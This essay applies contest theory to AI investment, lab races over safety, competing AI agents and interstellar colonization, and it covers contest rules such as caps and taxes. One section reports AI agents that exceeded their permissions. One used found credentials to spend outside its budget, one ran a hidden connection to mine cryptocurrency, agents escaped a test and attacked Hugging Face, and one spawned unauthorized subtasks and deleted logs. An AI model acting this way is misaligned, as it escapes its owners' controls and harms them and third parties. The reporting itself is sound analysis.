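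The race also makes firms commit too early. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion. The data centre will be worth $18 billion if demand for AI is strong and $4 billion if it is weak, with equal probability. Building today has an expected profit of $1 billion. Waiting a year, and then building only if demand is strong, has an expected profit of $4 billion. A company without rivals would therefore wait. But if a rival would take the market in the meantime, waiting earns nothing, so the company builds today. If demand is weak, it loses $6 billion, and so does every other company that made the same investment. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the rush for a head start makes a bust more likely.

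Debt makes the bust worse. A company that has borrowed may have to sell equipment to repay its lenders when revenue disappoints. AI chips have few other uses, so the likeliest buyers are rivals with the same problem, and the price collapses. Firms also own stakes in one another. A cloud company might invest in an AI lab, which in return promises to buy computing from the cloud company. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a customer. In the model, firms' failures can spread through such links.

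Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about 3 when demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices attract fewer additional purchases. This is probably because extra computing then adds little to the industry's total revenue, so more of each firm's gain comes from its rivals.

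The calibration shows how much firms would over-invest if they were in this kind of contest, but doesn't test whether they are. In its annual report, the BIS says only that the belief in a few eventual winners may partly drive the investment.

### Why 1.5 is not a dissipation rate

Rungcharoenkitkul's ratio is what firms invest divided by the efficient amount, while a dissipation rate is what they spend divided by the value of the prize. If the efficient amount is $500 billion and firms invest $750 billion, the ratio is 1.5. If they can recover none of that money, the dissipation rate is 75 percent when the dominant positions turn out to be worth $1 trillion and 150 percent when they are worth $500 billion.

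The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Take a much simpler example, in which four equal companies buy computing capacity and sell it at the market price. If they spend X million dollars on capacity in total, their combined revenue is

16√X million dollars

and each company's share of it equals its share of the capacity. Quadrupling the capacity only doubles the revenue, because the price falls.

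The companies would maximize their combined profit by spending $64 million to earn $128 million in revenue. If each maximizes its own profit, they spend $196 million in total and earn $224 million. They therefore spend about 3.1 times as much as would be best for them as a group, and 88 percent of the revenue they compete for.

In this example, a 1 percent fall in price increases sales by about 2 percent. If it increased them by only 1.25 percent, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to 5.7, but the dissipation rate would fall from 88 to 80 percent. Each company would hold back a little more because expanding would lower the price of its own capacity further, but companies acting as a group would hold back much more.

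Nobody can yet calculate the dissipation rate for the real build-out, because most of the prize lies years ahead, but we can estimate how large the prize would need to be. If 2026's $730 billion of equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10 percent annual return, that equipment alone has to earn about $170 billion a year after running costs.

### Racing to finish first

AI companies also race to develop more capable models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to devote to capabilities research. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, so they choose only how to use their chips, not how many to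 buy.

Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. But a lab that finishes early is more likely to win the prize, commercial leadership. Its chance of winning is

pᵢ = exp(−κTᵢ) / [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + exp(−κT₃)]

where T is the number of months a lab takes and κ measures how much a head start matters. In the main version κ is 0.075, so a lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. If all three finish a year earlier, their chances stay the same.

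Gan then asks when a lab would accept another month of delay. Let v be the amount by which the risk of catastrophe would fall if all N labs slowed down by a month. (Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) If only one lab slows down, the risk falls by v/N. In exchange, that lab receives its profits a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value, and its chance of winning falls, which costs it a further κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. The lab therefore slows down only if v/N is at least as large as these two costs together, or

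v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule slows all the labs equally, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the labs as a group gain from another month whenever v is at least r. The two thresholds differ for two reasons.

| Reason to avoid a month of delay | Reduction in risk needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Risk imposed on others: rivals share the benefit of one lab's caution | 0.50% |
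| The contest: a slower lab is less likely to win | 7.50% |
| Total for a racing lab | 8.25% |

With these numbers, racing labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule that is best for them as a group. Gan also calculates what happens when only one of the last two reasons is removed.

| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
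|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, with each lab counting all the risk it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but labs still ignore the risk to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs start to count all the risk they create. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction that a common rule achieves. If labs first start to count all the risk, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for part of the risk multiply each other's effects.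 A lab that bears a third of the risk it creates is three times as responsive to any reward for speed, including the prize, as a lab that bears all of it.

Most of the waste in this race is destroyed value. Racing leaves the labs with about 30 percent of the value they would expect under the common rule, even though they buy no extra chips. The labs' own measure of value combines their chance of survival with the delay before they earn anything.

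### Publishing everything

If every lab in Gan's model immediately published all its findings on capabilities, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. All three would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all three equally. A lab that did slightly less research would delay everyone's profits and reduce everyone's risk in the same proportion, so it would weigh the delay against the lower risk as the group does.

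Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that keeps its best work private has a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the labs publish.

### How much of this is assumed

The 18 months is an input to Gan's model, while the 69 months is a result. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group chose these numbers by judgement. Gan also assumes that the discount rate is 3 percent a year and that the prize makes up half of the labs' total value.

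The most important assumption is that racing labs use half their compute for capability research. Gan sets κ at whatever value makes this an equilibrium, so the contest accounts for all the racing that discounting and the risk imposed on others cannot explain. The calculation uses no data on how labs respond to the prospect of leadership.

The results also depend on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, for an average of 44 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, the other two reasons are enough to push research above half of computing, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although respondents weren't asked to assume a takeoff at full speed.

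The common rule's tiny research budget is also hard to take literally, because the labs lose only 3 percent a year from delay and the model leaves out what everyone else would lose by waiting years for better medicine or cheaper services. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, labs would use 7.7 percent of their computing for capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

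### Paying customers

Customers pay to use the computing, which is an obvious objection to calling the build-out a contest. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) finds strong demand at Amazon too.

If customers benefit, investment that is excessive for the companies may not be excessive for society. In the example with four companies, customers gain because competition lowers the price.

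| | Spent on capacity | Companies' profit | Customers' gain, after paying | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies maximize their combined profit | $64 million | $64 million | $128 million | $192 million |
| Each maximizes its own profit | $196 million | $28 million | $224 million | $252 million |
| Best for companies and customers together | $256 million | $0 | $256 million | $256 million |

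The companies invest three times as much as is best for them, but still less than is best for everyone. This is ordinary competition, and most of the profit they lose goes to their customers. Whether they invest too much therefore depends on whether customers' gains are counted. The BIS uses the contest model in its annual report to show that the industry's net surplus shrinks as investment grows, and could turn negative if AI falls short of expectations. But it defines this surplus as revenue minus investment and debt payments, which leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

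The objection is strongest for chips used to answer customers' requests. It is weaker for chips used to train a model so that one company can release it a month before a rival's similar model. Customers then get the better model a month sooner, which may be worth much less than the cost of the second training run. Cloud revenue is also imperfect evidence of demand, since some of it comes from AI labs spending money that the cloud companies invested in them.

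### Spending that creates its own market

A related objection is that the companies' investment creates the market they are competing for, so the prize isn't fixed. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat the amount companies invest as evidence of how large they expect that market to be. According to Windfall Trust's summary of the results, *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, the AI sector grows to between 8 and 39 percent of the economy, and output in 2030 is between 5 and 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. If anything like that happens, most of the prize will be new wealth rather than a rent.

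But companies in a contest invest heavily even when they expect a modest market. Suppose an economist sees the four companies in the example spend $196 million and assumes that they invest as a single company would. The economist would infer that they expect $392 million of revenue, when they expect $224 million. Wachter and Wachter's estimates depend on assumptions about market power, according to Windfall Trust. The more the companies invest to take business from one another, the less an economist can infer about the size of the market from their spending.

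AI companies can still be in a contest when their market is growing. Faster growth makes a dominant position more valuable, which gives each company a reason to spend more on winning it.

### Chips and knowledge that outlast the race

A company that loses the race still owns its data centres, and their remaining value offsets part of what it spent. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias and the dotcom boom, in which a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify. The railways stayed in use after investors had lost their money. Data centre buildings and power connections may also last for decades, but chips lose value within years as better ones appear.

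A fire sale hurts the seller more than it hurts society. If a company sells $10 billion of chips for $3 billion and the buyer puts them to a use worth $8 billion, the seller loses $7 billion and society loses $2 billion.

Knowledge can outlast the race too, as engineers change jobs and rivals copy successful methods. These spillovers make each dollar of research more useful to society but weaken the motive to spend it. In a lottery contest between two companies where each dollar of research helps the rival half as much as the company that spends it, each company spends a twelfth of the prize instead of a quarter, and the dissipation rate falls from 50 to 17 percent. Only immediate and complete publication, as in Gan's ideal case, would remove the contest.

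### Scarce chips and scarce power

As long as the supply of chips is fixed, bigger budgets only raise the price of chips, and the extra money is a transfer to the chipmakers. The headline spending figures therefore overstate the resources the race uses up.

There are signs that the race is making computing more expensive. Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices explain much of the growth in exports of AI-related goods, and that exporters of chips and other components, such as South Korea and Taiwan, have gained at the expense of countries that import them. Five firms earned 43 percent of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. The head of Singapore's central bank, Chia Der Jiun, also blames the race for competition over scarce chips and energy and for the rising cost of computing, TechNode Global reports. Microsoft's latest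 forecast fell by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

But higher prices don't necessarily end the race. In a lottery contest, rivals spend the same total when the price rises and get less computing for it. The BIS warns that shortages can even increase over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies and are stuck with those contracts if demand disappoints. High prices also give chipmakers a reason to build more factories, and once the factories open, the same budgets buy more chips and more electricity.

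When data centres bid up the price of scarce electricity, the extra that households and factories pay is a transfer to power producers. But a factory that closes because it can no longer afford electricity is a real loss that doesn't appear in any AI company's accounts.

Competition between AI developers can make their electricity cleaner. In Gui and Dai's model of two developers, competition cuts profit margins, so energy costs matter more to them and they have more reason to use renewable power. But if the market for AI is valuable enough, margins stay high despite the competition, and both developers keep expanding even when the additional electricity comes from fossil fuels.

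## The argument that rival AI agents would escalate compute and energy use

People still decide how many chips and how much power AI companies buy. If AI agents made these decisions themselves, would they keep raising their spending to beat one another? The argument that they would has five premises:

1. The agents want the same prize, which is indivisible or too scarce to satisfy them all.
2. More computing or energy raises an agent's chance of winning.
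3. An agent cannot recover what it spends.
4. The agents control how much they spend.
5. They cannot make a binding agreement that would cost them less.

The conclusion is that the agents spend a large share of the prize's value on acquiring resources.

This doesn't quite follow, because the premises allow for computing to have little effect on who wins. If the contest's decisiveness (r) is only 0.1, two equal agents together spend just 5 percent of the prize's value. A large difference in the agents' costs also lowers spending. The argument therefore also requires that winning depend heavily on spending, and that either the rivals be similar in strength or entry be so cheap that newcomers compete away the remaining profit.

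### Resources as a step towards other goals

The worry began with single agents. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, stated a broader "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any purpose. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy as examples of resources an agent could turn into extra hardware, backups and protection.

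In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open, but has no general bias towards acquiring resources. One reply is that money and computing are useful because they keep options open, so an agent that expects to make further choices will often want them.

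This dispute hardly affects the $1 million bounty. An agent competing for it has a known goal, and the rules reward computing directly.

### What a rival adds

In a lottery contest, an agent without rivals wins with a token outlay, and more computing is useless to it. If it has spent x and its rivals have spent S in total, another dollar adds this much to its expected winnings:

V · S / (x + S)²

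The table shows the result for an agent that has already spent $40,000 on the bounty.

| Rival's outlay | Expected winnings from another dollar |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $6.25 |
| $250,000 | $2.97 |
| $1,000,000 | $0.92 |

The agent wants more computing only because it improves its position relative to rivals. Even an agent with a modest goal can therefore have a strong reason to acquire resources if a rival stands in its way. The other tendency Omohundro describes, using resources efficiently, doesn't prevent this. Each agent can use its chips with perfect efficiency while most of their work offsets the work of rivals' chips.

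Contest theory also limits how much an agent would spend, which the instrumental convergence thesis does not. A profit-maximizing agent never spends more than the prize is worth, so agents competing for a $1 million bounty have no reason to take over a power grid. The prize would have to be far larger to justify that, such as lasting control of a market or a territory.

### Goals that run out

*Instrumental convergence* (2020) restricts the thesis to agents with unbounded final goals. Its example is a computer whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and which might turn the whole Earth into hardware to do so. But this goal has an end point, because more hardware is of little use to the computer once it has a checked proof.

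Limited goals prevent contests when prizes are plentiful. If ten agents each need one bounty and ten similar bounties are available, each agent can take a different one, whereas agents that always want more would compete for all ten. But if there is only one bounty, an agent that needs only that one will spend as much as an agent that always wants more, provided that both value it at $1 million.

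A goal that seems limited can also fail to limit how much compute an agent uses. An agent told only to win, with no penalty for using compute, will stop only when its budget runs out.

Nor does dividing the prize in proportion to outlay help, since the equilibrium outlays stay the same.

### Copies with the same goal

If two agents both want the flaw repaired and don't mind who gets paid, they have no reason to compete. But even copies of one model can be rivals if they work for different owners, because each is trying to get its own owner paid.

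Copies that do share a goal may still not trust each other. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a replicated system will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies'. The same doubt could lead copies to compete for resources. Suppose each of two copies believes there is a 90 percent chance that the other would spend the $1 million as they both intend, and that it would otherwise waste the money. Each then values its own victory at $1 million and the other's at $900,000. Winning rather than losing is worth only $100,000 to each copy, so in a lottery contest each spends $25,000, and together they dissipate 5 percent of the prize.

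### When more computing stops helping

More computing may add little after a certain point. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents money to improve a smaller model by retraining it or rewriting the software that runs it. Six agents each worked on five tests, with a budget of $500 per test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5 percent of its total budget, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83 percent. Claude Opus 5 achieved the best overall result and spent less than Opus 5.5.

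The researchers then doubled the budget for two of the agents on two of the tests. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points. The fourth fell by six points, although the agent had spent almost twice as much. Each combination was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. None of the four runs used up the budget, so the agents clearly didn't spend money just because they had it.

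However, they had no rivals. A tiny improvement that isn't worth buying for its own sake can be worth a lot if it moves an agent from second place to first. Suppose doubling an agent's computing raises the quality of its repair from 90 to 91 points out of 100. If the company measures quality precisely and pays only for the best repair, that point can win $1 million. If the company's scores are typically off by ten points either way, the extra computing barely changes the agent's chances. Diminishing returns in quality therefore curb spending only when they also make winning depend less on spending.

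### Chips that keep their value

The argument can still hold if agents can resell chips after a contest, because resale can lead them to buy more. Suppose two agents compete in a lottery contest for $1 million, chips are their only expense, and they can resell the chips for half the purchase price. A dollar's worth of chips then costs an agent only 50 cents. Each agent buys $500,000 of chips and resells them for $250,000, losing $250,000. If the chips had no resale value, each agent would lose the same amount but buy half as many chips.

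If the chips keep 90 percent of their value, each agent buys $2.5 million of them. Few agents could raise that much for a $1 million prize. Still, durability doesn't reduce the agents' losses in this example, and nobody else can use the chips while the contest lasts.

### Budgets set by owners

Owners can limit what their agents spend. In RSIGym, each service checks the agent's remaining budget before doing any work, and rejects requests that cost money once the budget is gone.

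But the owners who set the limits are rivals too. Suppose each of the ten owners competing for the bounty limits its agent to $10,000. The agents together spend $100,000, for a dissipation rate of 10 percent, and each owner expects a profit of $90,000. If one owner raises its limit to $210,000 while the others keep theirs, its agent wins 70 percent of the time and its expected profit rises to $490,000. The other owners then have a reason to respond, and if all ten keep adjusting in turn, the limits end up near the equilibrium of $90,000 each.

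A budget therefore protects an owner from an agent that overspends by mistake, but it doesn't stop escalation when the owner also gains by spending more.

### Agents that took computing they were not given

Budgets also depend on agents staying within them, and researchers have documented several cases in which agents did not.

In RSIGym, Opus 5 searched its working environment and found login credentials for its own model, which its owners paid for separately from the research budget. It wrote scripts to check its balance before and after each request, and the balance didn't change. A monitoring agent alerted the researchers, who stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests outside its budget, worth about six cents.

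*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a more serious case during the training of ROME, a model that carries out software tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers traced it to periods when the agent was running code. They found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and had used processors assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. This wasn't in its instructions or needed for its tasks. The developers call such behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but their observations don't show what purpose the mining served.

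In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and turned an outside service into an unauthorized message board. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an agent had broken into another customer's computing environment on the cloud platform Modal, and that the attack came from there.

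Other agents have overspent using access their owners gave them. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. Its owner had set no spending limit and after one day received a bill for $6,531, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894.

These cases show that agents can get past the limits their owners intended, or spend heavily when no limits are set. But none shows an agent acquiring compute to beat a rival, and in the Hugging Face attack the agents worked together.

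### Trying the argument on the bounty

The bounty is a single prize and the agents cannot recover the electricity they use, so their spending depends mainly on how hard the flaw is to repair. If any competent agent can repair it within an hour, the winner is probably whoever started first, and a bigger computing budget makes little difference. If the repair takes thousands of random attempts, the budget matters much more. If the company announces the winner immediately, the losers can stop work and save some of their planned spending.

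The agents could try to bargain instead. Two agents that each expect a profit of $250,000 could earn almost $500,000 each by spending very little and splitting the prize. This is a serious objection when two known rivals can make and enforce a deal. It is weaker when ten strangers compete, because any of them can secretly use more computing power, and new agents can join to take advantage of the others' restraint.

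### Many agents with one owner

Suppose instead that one owner wants a repair by Friday and values it at $20,000. Each agent costs $1,000 to run and has an independent 50 percent chance of success. The owner should run four agents. The fourth adds $1,250 to the expected value, because it helps only when the first three fail, but a fifth would add only $625. Although some of the work turns out to be unnecessary, the total cost of $4,000 was worth paying as insurance against failure.

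If the owner rewards only the agent that finds the repair, the agents become rivals. Suppose each of the four agents can buy its own computing, values the reward at $20,000, and has a chance of winning that depends on its share of total spending. In this lottery contest, they spend $15,000 between them. The owner creates this contest by how it measures success, and can end it by rewarding the agents for their joint result minus the total cost.

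An owner can also lose a lot of money when its agents aren't competing. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that in July 2026 a coding agent with no spending limit turned a request to check a user interface into 826 unauthorized subtasks, which used an estimated $78,000 of computing. Contest theory doesn't explain this loss, because the agent had no competitors and a spending cap would have stopped the agent without putting its owner at a disadvantage.

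### A race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a much larger contest, in which colonists spread from star to star and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. Nobody can easily enforce property rights, because the colonists travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", the ships that found new colonies. Many seeds are lost on the way.

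Hanson derives colonists' preference for speed from selection at the frontier rather than assuming it. If an average of two seeds from each frontier colony survived, some colonists could leave earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead of the others. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives, even if the colony launches a million. Frontier colonies use up their whole capacity for growth keeping pace, much as contestants use up their profits when entry is free.

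Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the large trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and then move on, so the model predicts large amounts of unused starlight and matter behind the frontier. The model doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race consumes, which could be most of them or less than a millionth. If colonists captured all the light of a star like the Sun for a million years, they would use about 0.01 percent of the light it emits in its lifetime. To waste most of a star, they would need a way to burn its matter much faster.

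Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that advanced civilizations can do this by converting matter directly into energy. If a group builds a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed as a share of the speed of light is

√(1 − f²)

The table shows how quickly the benefit of extra energy declines.

| Resources built into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to travel 1,000 light years |
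|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 1,155 years |
| 10% | 99.5% | 1,005 years |
| 1% | 99.995% | 1,000 years and 18 days |

A group that moves from the second row to the third gives up nine-tenths of its probes and arrives only five years earlier. That would not be worthwhile for a group travelling alone. But if the first group to arrive gets the whole star system, a five-year lead is as valuable as a 100-year lead.

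Physical limits may stop this escalation. At very high speeds, a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg notes that once both groups reach the highest safe speed, neither can gain an advantage by using more energy. They may then gamble on probes that are likely to fail. They could also send more probes to each star, which would make the race more like a lottery than an all-pay auction.

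A large difference in resources can prevent the race. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to every target of the poorer one. The poorer group does better if it can launch in secret. Launching early isn't always an advantage. On a journey of a billion light years at nearly the speed of light, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by about one part in a billion.

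Equal groups have no such easy outcome. Suppose two groups each own half of a galaxy and compete in a lottery contest for a second galaxy of equal value. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, or half of what it owns.

Selection for speed also needs many generations. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilization could launch probes towards the entire reachable universe with modest energy and resources. If most probes travel directly, few generations separate the first colonists from the last, so selection has little time to change what they value. Sandberg cautions that this plan wasn't designed for speed, and that competition within a civilization might lead to a different one.

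Colonists who value something besides speed could also race as hard as anyone until no unclaimed stars remain within reach, and only then use their resources for what they value. The race would end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. This strategy keeps the fastest and least scrupulous colonists from taking everything, but those who follow it don't recover the resources they used to keep up.

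Hanson's 1998 model leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies. But Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

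## Contest rules that lower or raise total spending

Most contests on Earth have an organizer who sets the rules, unlike a race between interstellar colonists. The software company decides how to award its bounty, and a regulator may be able to tax or limit the computing that AI companies buy. Economists have worked out how many such rules affect total spending, mostly to advise organizers who want contestants to try harder. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, describe how to do this as a long-standing question of theory and practice. An organizer who wants to save computing or electricity should usually do the opposite of what this literature recommends.

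### Fewer entrants and more luck

If the company admits two equal agents instead of ten to the lottery version of its bounty, total spending falls from $900,000 to $500,000. If it keeps all ten but lowers the contest's decisiveness, r, from 1 to ½, spending falls to $450,000. If it makes both changes, spending falls to $250,000.

Limiting entry doesn't reduce average total spending if the highest spender always wins, because two equal agents then spend a combined $1 million on average, just as ten do. Shutting out some teams may also lead many of the others to work harder. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* examined 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned rivals at random. Most contestants performed worse when they had more rivals, although the most skilled performed better. The study measured performance, not spending, so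 it is only indirect evidence.

The company could make the bounty less decisive by drawing the winner at random from all the repairs that pass its tests by Friday. But profits would then attract more agents, unless the company also limited entry. Owners could also gain by posing as several contestants. With r = ½, an outlay counts as its square root, so $90,000 under one name counts as 300. The same money split equally among four names counts as 4 × 150, or 600.

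Splitting an outlay among several names gains nothing in a lottery contest, because each outlay counts in proportion to its size. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, consider ways to divide a computing job among providers whose identities the buyer cannot check. They want to keep several providers in business, even if that costs more than giving all the work to the cheapest. Of their three schemes, only the one based on a Tullock contest gives providers no reason to bid under several names.

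### Paying the losers

Suppose two agents compete in a lottery contest for $100, and the organizer gives $70 to the winner and $30 to the loser instead of giving it all to the winner. Each agent gets at least $30 whatever it spends, so they compete only for the other $40. The organizer still pays $100, but the agents' total spending falls from $50 to $20, and each agent's expected profit rises from $25 to $40.

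But higher profits attract newcomers. Suppose the software company pays the winner $700,000 and splits $300,000 equally among the losers, and entering costs each owner $40,000.

| Prizes | Agents that enter | Outlay in the contest | Cost of entry | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 for the winner | 5 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $700,000 for the winner, $300,000 for the losers | 10 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

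Consolation prizes therefore save resources only if the company also limits entry. It would also have to check that losing agents made a real attempt, or owners would register idle agents to collect the prizes.

If the highest spender always wins, giving part of a fixed prize fund to the agent in last place lowers total spending. In an all-pay auction between equals with a prize for each rank, every agent expects a profit equal to the prize for last place. Three agents competing for $1 million therefore spend the full million on average if the top two get $500,000 each and the last gets nothing. If the prizes are $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000, each agent expects a profit of $200,000 and average total spending falls to $400,000.

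Making a contest less competitive can even increase the amount of computing that agents buy. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied contests between equals in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. They found that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort, as does adding contestants. Suppose that x units of computing cost x² dollars and that three agents compete in an all-pay auction. Splitting the $1 million prize equally between the top two, instead of giving it all to the winner, leaves the three agents' average total bill at $1 million but raises the amount of computing by 11 percent. The same money buys less computing when there is a single prize because agents more often make very large bids, and the last units in a large bid are the most expensive.

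The effect on electricity use depends on why costs rise. If agents pay a premium to get chips quickly, 11 percent more computing means 11 percent more electricity. But if x measures the quality of the repair, and each improvement takes more computing than the last, electricity use rises and falls with spending, which stays the same.

Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela showed in 2001 that, when contestants know only their own ability, a single prize produces the most effort if the unit cost of effort is constant. An organizer who wants less effort should therefore split the prize. If the unit cost rises with effort, however, several prizes can produce more effort than one. According to *Choosing your own luck*, the effect of splitting the prize is less clear if unit costs rise over some ranges and fall over others.

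### Caps that raise spending

In a lottery contest, a cap below what contestants would spend in equilibrium reduces spending, just as a tight budget does. But Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a cap can increase spending in an all-pay auction between unequal rivals.

Suppose again that the prize is worth $100 to the favourite and $25 to the underdog. Without a cap, the favourite can always outbid the underdog, so the underdog stays out three times in four. If the organizer caps bids at $12, the favourite loses this advantage. Both bid $12 and a coin toss decides the winner. The underdog is willing to pay $12 because an even chance at $25 is worth $12.50.

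| Cap | Average total spending | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15.60 | 87.5% |
| $20 | $15.60 | 87.5% |
| $12 | $24.00 | 50% |
| $8 | $16.00 | 50% |
| $5 | $10.00 | 50% |

Any cap between about $7.80 and $12.50 increases spending and lets the underdog win more often. When the agents value the prize equally, a cap doesn't raise average spending. If two agents each value the bounty at $1 million, a cap of $200,000 cuts their average combined spending from $1 million to $400,000, while a cap above $500,000 doesn't change it.

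Low caps can also attract contestants that would otherwise stay out. If one contestant values the prize at $100 and four value it at $25, a cap of $4.90 leads all five to bid the cap, for a total of $24.50. In the bargaining model from *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* (Drazen, Limão and Stratmann), a moderate cap makes lobbying more profitable, so more lobbies form and total contributions may rise.

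The increase depends on how the organizer breaks ties. If the favourite wins all ties, a cap of $12 lowers average spending to about $9.80, and the favourite wins 97 percent of the time. Pastine and Pastine similarly find in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* that when the politician prefers one lobbyist's position, tightening a cap that already restricts bids always reduces expected contributions.

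A cap is less risky for an organizer that applies it to many contests. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) found that a lower cap may increase spending in a particular contest but always reduces expected spending before anyone knows how much the contestants value the prize. Suppose each of two agents is equally likely to value a prize at any amount up to $1 million, and both learn both values before bidding. A cap of $250,000 lowers their average combined spending from $278,000 to $251,000.

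Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested caps on bids with 240 participants in Bonn. The prize was worth 180 points to the stronger bidder in each pair and 60 to the weaker.

| | No effective cap: predicted | No effective cap: observed | Cap of 29: predicted | Cap of 29: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bidder | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weaker bidder | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

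The cap encouraged the weaker bidders to bid more, but the stronger ones bid less, so total spending hardly changed. In theory everyone should have bid the maximum of 29, so every mistake lowered the total. More than a fifth of the weaker bidders' bids were zero.

Competent AI agents would probably come closer to the prediction, because 29 was the most profitable bid for both types of bidder, even given other people's mistakes. This cap is therefore more likely to increase spending among such agents than among students. The experiment had only six independent groups for each version, so it could also have missed a moderate effect.

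### Taxes and fines

Contestants can often exceed a cap if they are willing to pay for it. After the 1999 Israeli election, the winning candidate's party was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein's comment on Che and Gale's paper, analyses all-pay auctions in which contestants can exceed the cap at an extra cost. If the extra cost is the same for both contestants, a cap enforced by fines works like a tax, because they bid less but each one's average total cost and chance of winning stay the same.

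A tax has the same effect in a lottery contest. If the government taxes computing at 100 percent, the price of computing doubles and each agent buys half as much. Ten agents competing for the bounty still pay $900,000 in total, but only $450,000 goes to computing and the rest is tax. A tax at rate t divides the real resources used by 1 + t. The agents' profits don't change, so the tax, unlike a consolation prize, attracts no newcomers.

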